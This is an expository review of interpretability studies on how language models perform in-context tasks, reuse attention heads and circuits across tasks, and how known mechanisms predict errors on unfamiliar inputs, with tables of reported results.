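To label a new film review well from a prompt of reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model must recognise that the answer is one of these two words and work out which one fits. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call these steps task recognition and task learning, and look for separate attention heads that carry them out.

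For each label $y$, the model has a vector $u_y$ that it uses to compute that label's logit. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that these vectors span. A head with output $a$ gets the scores

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label and $y'$ runs over the others. The recognition score is high if the head promotes the labels as a group or distinguishes strongly between them. The learning score is high if what the head contributes within this space favours the correct label over its rivals.

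In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over seven datasets. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example reviews, which leaves nothing to learn from them, removing the learning heads made little further difference.

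Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, and removing them mainly made the model give answers outside the list. The heads that Yang and colleagues removed as induction heads included high-ranking recognition heads, so the damage may come from the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt excluded. This could reconcile the result with the finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy in larger models. Induction heads also naturally attend to earlier labels, since each label follows the same word or punctuation mark.

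Recognition heads and induction heads were similar across datasets, while learning heads varied widely, and this is the most useful result for predictions about new tasks. Someone who has identified the heads for film reviews can expect some of the same heads to restrict the answers on a different classification task, but has much less reason to expect the same heads to choose the correct label. The usefulness of recognition heads also depends on the kind of task. Injecting their output restored accuracy on classification prompts without examples, but injecting the output of learning heads worked better when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment.

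### Right of the query, left of the query

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of what a copying mechanism predicts. In its retrieval tasks, a model reads a string of characters and then a query character from that string. If the string is "k 4 t 9 b" and the query is "t", the token to the right is "9", which an induction head can supply, and the token to the left is "4".

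A similar pair of heads could supply the 4. The previous-token head has already stored "preceded by 4" at the first "t". A second head would attend from the query to that earlier "t" and copy the stored token instead of the "t" itself. Veitsman and colleagues call this second head an anti-induction head. Copying a whole string forwards or backwards is the same operation repeated.

They first worked out what the architecture allows, using a small formal language called C-RASP[pos]. Its programs can count the earlier positions that have some property, compare such counts, and look back by a fixed distance. Earlier work had proved that if such a program can solve a task, a transformer that learns the task under an idealised form of training will also handle longer inputs than it saw in training. There is experimental evidence that transformers fail on longer inputs when no such program exists,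 but no proof. The earlier proof covers models with absolute position encodings or no position encodings, while the large models in this study use a different kind.

For retrieval with a query that occurs once, the program notes which token precedes each position, records which pairs of neighbours occur, and answers $a$ if the pair "query, $a$" is among them. The leftward version looks for "$a$, query", so the theory treats left and right alike. If the query occurs several times, a program exists for finding the neighbour of its first occurrence but not of its last. Copying is possible only if all tokens are different. These claims were settled before any large model was tested, and they concern inputs longer than those in training.

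The researchers then gave few-shot prompts containing strings of 10 to 50 characters to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each task, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Does theory guarantee longer inputs? | Large models, from a prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-2, longer inputs |
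|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a query that occurs once | yes, both sides | right better than left | perfect on both sides |
| Neighbour of the first of several occurrences | yes, both sides | poor, right better than left | perfect on both sides |
| Neighbour of the last of several occurrences | no | poor, right better than left | accuracy drops |
| Copying without repeated tokens | yes, both directions | forwards better than backwards | perfect in both directions |
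| Copying with repeated tokens | no | forwards nearly perfect, backwards worse | accuracy drops |

The gap between right and left appeared in every large model, at every length and with every prompt template, including one that gave only examples, so the wording of the instructions cannot explain it. The theory did not predict the gap, since it makes no distinction between the two sides. After observing it, Veitsman and colleagues proposed that pre-training strengthens induction more than anti-induction because continuing a repeated phrase is more often the right prediction in text.

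They checked this explanation on the copying tasks. Removing the induction heads' contribution ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while removing that of the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. After fine-tuning, the gap largely disappeared. Both circuits therefore cause the behaviour. The evidence that the difference in their strength causes the gap is slightly weaker, because fine-tuning changes much else in a model, and the researchers did not strengthen the anti-induction heads alone.

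The theory succeeds in the last column, where it correctly predicts for every task whether the fine-tuned model would cope with longer inputs. This prediction covers both new inputs and a model's later training. However, it concerns one older model, and the researchers counted only training runs in which the loss fell to zero. The theory does not predict what a model will do when it is only prompted. Large models did badly on the task involving the first of several occurrences, which the theory classes as learnable. They were nearly perfect at copying short strings with repeated tokens, an ability that the theory predicts will not extend to longer strings.

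To see whether copying repeated tokens would fail on longer text, the researchers asked the models to copy nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Some tokens in a paragraph always had the same successor, and others had several. An induction head is enough to copy the successor when there is only one, so the researchers hypothesised that errors would never start after those tokens. In outputs of roughly the right length, errors almost always started after tokens with several possible successors. This shows that the models match on too short a stretch of preceding text, though any copying method with that weakness would make the same errors. The researchers could not predict what form an error would take.

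### What to expect of an untested prompt

Suppose a prompt in a format nobody has tried before lists machine parts, each followed by a random serial code. If the prompt ends by repeating the name of a part listed once, the induction mechanism gives good reason to expect the model to produce the right code, however strange the names are. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives other evidence on this kind of task, using synthetic token sequences that models learn from the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing, while removing as many other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but still better than chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task.

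If the prompt ends with a code and asks for the part, the answer is to the left of the code's earlier appearance, and we should expect more mistakes. Veitsman and colleagues found the same gap when they gave Llama models a list of software changes, newest first. The models repeated the list almost perfectly in that order but did worse when they had to reverse it. The Qwen models could hardly do the task at all, which we had no reason to expect from their induction heads. The mechanism helps us predict where mistakes are likely, but not which code the model will give when a part occurs several times with different codes.

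The expectation fails most clearly when the answer is not in the prompt. If the examples pair each part with its French name, an induction head can help the model predict a French word, and the model may also have heads that match words across languages. But whether it gives the right word depends on its vocabulary and on heads that represent the task, and a high induction score is not evidence that the model has either.

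## Do different abilities use the same parts of the model?

Knowing how a model does one task helps us predict how it does another only if the tasks share some machinery, as "Nobel Peace" and "Golden Gate" would if one head handled both. Prompts that make the shared part fail in one task should then make it fail in the other. But two tasks can also depend on the same part without working in the same way, just as a radio and a torch both need batteries.

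### From people's names to coloured pencils

The best-studied case of reuse involves indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The task is easy to score because the answer is a single word and the main alternative is the other name. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced the task, explains the ability with 26 attention heads in seven groups, but acknowledges gaps in the explanation.

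Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same main steps in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass this on to the end of the prompt, as a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the names and copy the one that gets most of their attention, which is now "Mary".

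A "negative mover" head also attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

Merullo and colleagues' comparison task, Coloured Objects, shows the model one solved example and then a new question. For example, the model might be given a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and have to name the pencil's colour. They chose this task because they suspected it needs a similar process, in which the model detects a repeated word and uses it to choose among options in the prompt.

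The circuits were very similar. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt. This information steers the mover heads' attention towards the right answer, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI steer it away from a wrong one. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, which is about chance for three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made no difference.

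If we count the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits share 25 heads. Four others belong only to IOI (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three belong only to Coloured Objects (the content gatherers). The overlap is 25 out of 32 heads, or 78%.

The IOI and Coloured Objects circuits overlap far more than the circuits for any two tasks would. Merullo and colleagues also traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 medium, where they expected little overlap because the task relies mostly on MLPs. Of the 18 components in its circuit, only three (16.7%) were also in the IOI circuit and four (22.2%) in the Coloured Objects circuit, and most of these were ordinary induction heads. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", they thought the model might reuse mover heads to extract the answer from "France", and most of the components that wrote directly to the logits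 were mover heads.

### Repairing the weaker task

GPT-2 medium always answered the Coloured Objects question with one of the three available colours, but it chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were also active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. Replacing their output slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer.

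If the mover heads respond to inhibition in the same way on both tasks, a better inhibition signal should correct the model's errors on Coloured Objects. To test this, the researchers forced the inhibition heads, the negative mover, or both to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Coloured Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
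| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to carry it out, so they were in effect giving the model the answer. The rise in accuracy alone therefore proves little, especially about the negative mover, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

The better evidence comes from further along the circuit, where the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours after the intervention and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. We would expect these changes from how the IOI circuit works, but the intervention could have failed to produce them. So we have good reason to think these two tasks can use the same mechanism for choosing among options.

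The unaltered model, though, does not use that mechanism properly on Coloured Objects. Someone who knew only that GPT-2 medium is excellent at IOI and that the two circuits overlap by 78% would probably expect it to do well on Coloured Objects too. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question is about arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it. If so, whether a shared part works on a new task can depend on when its input is ready, which an overlap figure does not measure.

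### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Merullo and colleagues worked with one model and a few tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were IOI, two-digit addition, evaluating true-or-false expressions, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

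Patching every part separately on a thousand examples per task would take too long, so they used two approximations:

- **EAP-IG** (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) takes the difference in a part's activation between the original and the corrupted prompt. It multiplies this by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that activation, averaged over several steps between the two prompts.
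- **RelP** (relevance patching) also multiplies the difference in activation by a gradient, but calculates the gradient as if attention patterns and some other quantities were fixed.

For each example $i$, the highest-scoring 10% of parts form the circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every part that appears in at least half of these. A circuit is *consistent* if different examples of the task use mostly the same parts, and *specific* if it differs meaningfully from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measure the two properties as follows:

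$$\text{reuse} = \operatorname{mean}_i \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad \text{specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \operatorname{mean}_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the specificity gap is 2 points. The "addition circuit" then matters hardly more to addition than the other circuits do on average.

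They ran the analysis once with whole components (attention heads and MLPs) and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of the neuron circuits. The choice of ablation doesn't explain this difference. When Li and Subramani ablated with average activations instead of zeros, the gaps were still only 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and above 30 for neurons.

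### Why the circuits overlap

Most of the overlap between component circuits consists of MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLPs and three are attention heads. One of these heads sends most of its attention to the start-of-text marker, whatever the prompt. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLPs do general work that all later computation relies on, such as supplying stored knowledge or converting tokens into a usable form.

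In the Gemma models, defining a circuit as the top 10% of components makes overlap almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each circuit contains about 24. An average EAP-IG circuit includes 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLPs, and any two sets of 20 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 14. Removing almost every MLP will also ruin performance on nearly any task, which leaves little room for a specificity gap.

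This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads and overlap less, yet their EAP-IG gaps are also close to zero. Li and Subramani therefore split each pair of circuits into components shared by both tasks and components used by only one. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the components used only by that task hurt other tasks about as much as it hurt the task itself. For addition, however, removing the components that its partner task did not use reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. Some abilities therefore do have their own components at this level.

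A model could use the same method on different examples even if it reuses few neurons between them. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B and got similar results. On IOI, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples, but removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A model could therefore follow the same steps for "Mary" and "Robert" but represent the names with different features.

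The neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, where Merullo and colleagues found the shared mechanism. Merullo and colleagues searched only for heads and let the MLPs recompute their outputs normally, so their 78% does not come from the MLPs that dominate the overlap here. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their figures. Li and Subramani's objection to earlier work still applies, though. Two tasks may share a part because they use a common algorithm or because every task needs that part, and overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases.

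### Two methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts that two circuits have in common by the number that appear in either:

$$J(S, T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

Suppose EAP-IG finds ten parts for addition and ten for IOI, with seven in common. Together the two circuits contain 13 different parts, so $J = 7/13 \approx 0.54$. Suppose RelP also finds ten parts for addition, but only four of them are in EAP-IG's addition circuit. Together the two addition circuits contain 16 different parts, so $J = 4/16 = 0.25$.

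Changing the method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23.

This is partly because the methods favour different kinds of component. EAP-IG selects more components from early layers, and in the Gemma models it selects almost only MLPs. RelP circuits also overlap less between tasks, with a Jaccard index of 0.11 to 0.31 depending on the model and the size of the circuit. So a finding that two tasks share half their circuit depends partly on the method. By the same measure, the overlap between IOI and Coloured Objects is 0.78, but this came from path patching with a different threshold, so we can't usefully compare it with the 0.56.

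Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A network may contain several sets of parts that can each perform the same task, as the different sets of heads for the greater-than task suggested. This makes prediction harder, because a new task might use a set that the researchers never identified.

### Brackets that need closing

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this kind of redundancy in a programming task. If a line of code opens three brackets, the model has to close three. The tokenisers of the seven models they studied have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, which gives four closely related sub-tasks. They used the logit lens to check whether each head by itself ranked the right token above the other three.

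Across the seven models, 169 heads were right at least 70% of the time on some sub-task, and 145 of these reached that level on only one. Only one head, head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7B, reached it on all four. It was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

So even four versions of what looks like one skill mostly rely on different heads, and the general mechanism competes with many narrow ones. Rai and colleagues argue that models fail when the unreliable parts outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they ranked heads by how many sub-tasks they handled and how reliably they favoured the right token, then amplified the output of the best ones. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% both at closing three brackets and at closing four. In Pythia-6.9B, amplifying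 either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

The researchers ranked the heads using examples from all four sub-tasks, so the result shows that a few heads can serve several sub-tasks, but not that a head chosen using the first three would also work for the fourth. The logit lens also measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer, so it misses heads that help with several sub-tasks indirectly.

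### A bad habit shared across 19 relations

Shared heads can also produce the same mistake in many settings. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. Earlier work had argued that the heads that cause it mostly differ from one relation to another.

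In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 relations in four families, including capitals, typical colours, parts of objects and kinds of animal. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads (out of 1,024) whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations.

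They set out what each hypothesis predicts. If the heads were specific to one relation, removing them should hardly help with any other. If they were fully general, removal should help equally, however similar the relations are. If the sets contained both kinds, removal should help most on the same relation, less within the same family, and least in a different family. The results matched this last prediction.

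Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search appear in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets. This is only weak evidence of sharing, since we would expect about 63 to appear even if each of those sets were 80 heads chosen at random. The average overlap is more convincing, because a single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about six expected by chance.

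Removing the mixed set worked slightly better on average than removing a relation's own set (1.46 versus 1.40, where 1 means the removal exactly cancels the effect of the misleading sentence). Removing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect or made things worse.

Unlike the shared MLPs in Li and Subramani's circuits, these heads are not needed for every task. When Zheng and Shi removed the mixed set of heads, the model still completed ordinary facts about as well as before, and did not get notably worse at simple tasks such as learning a spelling correction from examples. This suggests a mechanism with a fairly narrow function that operates across many subjects. But all 19 relations test the same behaviour with similar sentences, so this is closer to prediction on new inputs than on new tasks.

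### Learning to handle longer problems

None of these studies shows that sharing parts helps a model generalise. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Extrapolation by Association*. Small transformers trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer numbers. When the researchers also trained the models to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, they could often add numbers longer than any they had been trained to add.

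The same thing happened with pairs of string tasks and with two ways of finding a path through a maze. It did not happen when the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so longer inputs alone do not produce the effect. Results also varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights, so we cannot predict whether a particular model will benefit just from knowing that two tasks are related.

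Pre-training on ordinary text had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short sums and short mazes. Later checkpoints did better on longer ones, even though the pre-trained model could barely do the sums before fine-tuning and had never seen the tokens used for the mazes. The researchers did not identify which parts of the model were responsible for the improvement.

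In the small models, they did compare the heads used for each task. They replaced the output of each of the 36 heads with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell. This gave one map of the heads that matter for addition and another for subtraction, which they compared at different points in training. When the maps were more alike, the model's performance on long sums was closer to its performance on long subtractions. The string tasks showed the same trend, but similarity between the attention patterns themselves correlated with transfer only in arithmetic.

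This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. Better training might improve long addition and make the maps more alike without one causing the other. The measure itself may also produce the correlation, because removing a head can't lower accuracy much on a task the model is already failing. Cai and colleagues found no correlation when they paired addition with copying the first number, but that pair never showed transfer, so transfer probably varied too little for a correlation to appear.

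### Does reuse explain generalisation?

One interpretation of these results is that models build general-purpose mechanisms during training and generalise by applying them to new tasks. Li and Subramani raise this possibility, noting that learning from a prompt probably works because a model can apply the same retrieval operations in new contexts. The other interpretation is that the overlap mostly reflects parts that every task needs, in which case finding them in two circuits gives no reason to expect the model to treat the tasks alike.

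The second reading is safer when the only evidence is an overlap figure. Circuits for addition and for science questions overlap heavily, yet we wouldn't expect a model's accuracy at addition to predict its accuracy on science questions. The first reading has better support where researchers have intervened on the shared part and found that it does the same job in both tasks. Examples are the repair of Coloured Objects and the addition mechanism that Llama also uses for months and weekdays. But the researchers chose these tasks because they expected them to be related, so we can't tell from these successes how common such reuse is.

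Cai and colleagues' models are small enough to retrain many times, so they could be used to test directly whether reuse causes the transfer. One group of models could use the same 18 heads for addition and subtraction, while another used 18 heads for addition and the other 18 for subtraction. The MLPs would have to be shared or split in the same way, because otherwise the tasks could still share MLPs in the second group. Each task would have the same number of parts in both groups. If reuse causes the transfer, only the models with shared parts should learn to add longer numbers. If both groups learn this equally well, the shared parts are not the cause.

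Researchers can't retrain a large pre-trained model in this way, but they could find the circuit for one task and exclude every part that also matters for several unrelated tasks of similar difficulty. Based on the remaining parts, they would predict which new tasks the model will do worse on when those parts are disabled, and what errors it will make, before running any tests. If the overlap consists only of general-purpose parts, either nothing useful will remain, or disabling what remains will hurt the predicted tasks no more than the others.

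## Can a known mechanism predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A new task may use different parts of a model, which makes success on it hard to predict. Prediction should be easier when only the inputs change. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly answered 96% of questions about whether a price in dollars fell within a given range, but only 91% when a £ sign replaced the dollar sign, although the sign doesn't change the correct answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how the model makes this comparison lets someone tell which of its answers are wrong.

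### A simpler program inside the network

They describe mechanisms using causal abstraction. Researchers write a small program for the task and claim that the network implements it. Each variable in the program should correspond to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part should affect the output just as changing the variable would. (A later section covers formal objections to this idea.)

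The program for the price task makes two checks and answers yes if the item passes both:

$$\text{answer} = [\text{item} > \text{lower bound}] \wedge [\text{item} < \text{upper bound}]$$

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests whether the network computes such a variable. Suppose two prompts ask whether an item's price is between $5 and $10. In the base prompt, the item costs $3, which fails the lower check and passes the upper one. In the source prompt, it costs $12, which passes the lower check and fails the upper one. The answer to both is no. Researchers patch the activations thought to hold the lower check from the source into the base. If the program is right, the item now passes both checks and the answer should change to yes. That yes could not have been copied from the source, because the source's answer is no.

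Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds where a variable is stored. It assumes that the variable occupies a small set of directions in the residual stream, which form the rows of a matrix $Q$, and swaps only the part of the activation $r$ that lies along them:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts $Q$ to maximise the share of swaps that produce the answer the program requires. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Llama, Huang and colleagues located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12. They also noticed that the model may take a shortcut by answering no as soon as an item fails the lower check.

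### From swaps to predictions

Counterfactual simulation uses these swaps to judge a new answer. Suppose the model says that an item costing £7 is between £5 and £10. If it reached this answer by the usual mechanism, its activations should contain a clear "passed" for each check. To test this, the researchers use the new prompt as the source and take as bases a number of familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. They swap in one variable at a time and count how often the result is what the program requires:

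$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer after swap } i = \text{answer the program requires}\right]$$

If the £ sign has disrupted the lower check, swapping the activations will not reliably make the model respond to the base inputs as if the item had passed that check, so the score will be low.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. Researchers use only correctly answered prompts to train a linear classifier that predicts the variable's value from the model's activations along the directions DAS found. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in its best guess. If it gives "passed" and "failed" similar probabilities, the model's answer may be wrong.

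Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output. The other trains a correctness probe on examples of right and wrong answers, usually at the last token of the prompt. Like any probe, the correctness probe may rely on information the model does not use.

### Five tasks and ten changes

The researchers chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing what the task required. Besides the price task, the tests include indirect object identification (the task with John and Mary) and three tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand.

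| Task | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: is a price within a range? | 96% | £ for $: 91%; typing errors: 80% |
| Indirect object identification | 98% | names of Chinese poets, in Chinese: 83%; reworded prompt: 71% |
| RAVEL: which country is a city in? | 90% | translated template: 86%; both examples from one country: 78% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 65% | options named Alfa, Bravo and so on: 60%; an extra option saying "The correct answer is A": 55% |
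| UnlearnHP: pretend not to know Harry Potter | 97% | longer passages: 96%; reworded question: 92% |

They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The next table shows one change for each task. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of the confidence method.

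| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Correctness probe, last token | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, £ for $ | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

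Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. On familiar price questions, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Changing the currency sign reduced the probe's score to 0.627, so comparing the methods only on familiar prompts would have led to the wrong choice.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores grew as the prompts became harder for the model. When both examples in the RAVEL prompt were cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score both reached about 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy was 72%. The confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

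Value probing was much less consistent, and the results of counterfactual simulation depend on how answers are compared. The formula above compares whole answers, which requires a rule for recognising a yes or a no in the model's output. A version that uses the probabilities of the first few tokens scored only 0.624 on the currency change, no better than the older methods. On MMLU, the gains were small, and confidence did better on familiar prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the known mechanism covers only how the model selects the position of an option, not how it solves the algebra or law question.

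Part of the benefit comes from probing at the right location. With Chinese names, an ordinary correctness probe scored 0.607 at the last token and 0.806 at the location of the causal variable. Directions with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better on familiar prompts. But some directions in early layers controlled the output well and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

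### What the prediction covers

These methods estimate whether a particular answer on a known task is right. They can't predict that the model will acquire a new ability, because they need a task the model already performs well and a proposed program for it. They also don't predict from the mechanism alone that a £ sign will cause trouble. Researchers have to run the model on the new prompt and examine its activations. This is closer to fault detection than forecasting, but fault detection that still works on unfamiliar prompts is useful.

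The tests outside the price and name tasks also show that knowing part of a mechanism can be enough to predict behaviour, which is useful because few real tasks have a fully known mechanism. The evidence comes mostly from one model. On familiar RAVEL prompts, counterfactual simulation also did better than confidence in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost. DAS also assumes that variables lie along straight directions, so it may miss variables stored in a more complicated form.

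Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) reproduced the result only in part for computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, they asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct. They used DAS to find the directions that control the yes or no verdict. They then trained predictors of whether a verdict was right, using programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java), and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing had an AUC-ROC 0.09 above output confidence after the change of language and, on average, 0.04 above the best non-causal method. The advantage did not carry over consistently to gpt-oss, or to a change from algorithmic puzzles to practical programming tasks.

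Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from the directions themselves, not the swaps. In the earlier study, however, the method that used swaps was the strongest, and value probing was often weak. The 2026 result therefore supports looking where the model computes its answer, but not a general preference for counterfactual simulation.

Their second target was whether the program itself was correct. Several methods transferred well between the two sets of programming problems, but largely because they recognised problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at picking the better of two solutions to the same problem. Any such predictor can therefore get a high AUC-ROC by detecting difficult questions, which requires no knowledge of how the model answered.

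### Counting brackets or nesting them

The methods so far judge individual answers from one model. A different problem arises when two models do equally well on familiar inputs but have learned different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, using training data that fits two rules. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Then

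$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n) \qquad\qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Type used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `((()` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

The third string breaks the nesting rule because its first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. Every model learned to label familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings of the third type. They scored answers by the nesting rule, so a model that follows this rule perfectly gets 100% and one that counts brackets gets 0%.

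Most models clustered near one of the two rules, but 18 formed a third group that the experiment was not designed to produce. These models answered true whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

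The rule a model learned depended strongly on its depth and on weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule. With weight decay they all used the counting rule, and without it 18 of the 30 used the first-symbol rule. Two-layer models tended to learn the nesting rule, especially with weight decay. Three-layer models varied most, and weight decay made them more likely to learn the counting rule. Even with the same architecture and weight decay, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could change a model's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

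### Attention patterns that reveal the rule

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the final token of each familiar string. In some heads, this attention distinguishes positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. They called a head "hierarchical" if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

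They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would nest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the head were right on more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that did this well had the head, so its absence is weaker evidence of how a model will behave than its presence. Only three of the 270 models nested perfectly.

They then made predictions about held-out models. The table gives the AUC-ROC for distinguishing models that nest from those that don't.

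| Information used | Held-out models with familiar training settings | Held-out models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

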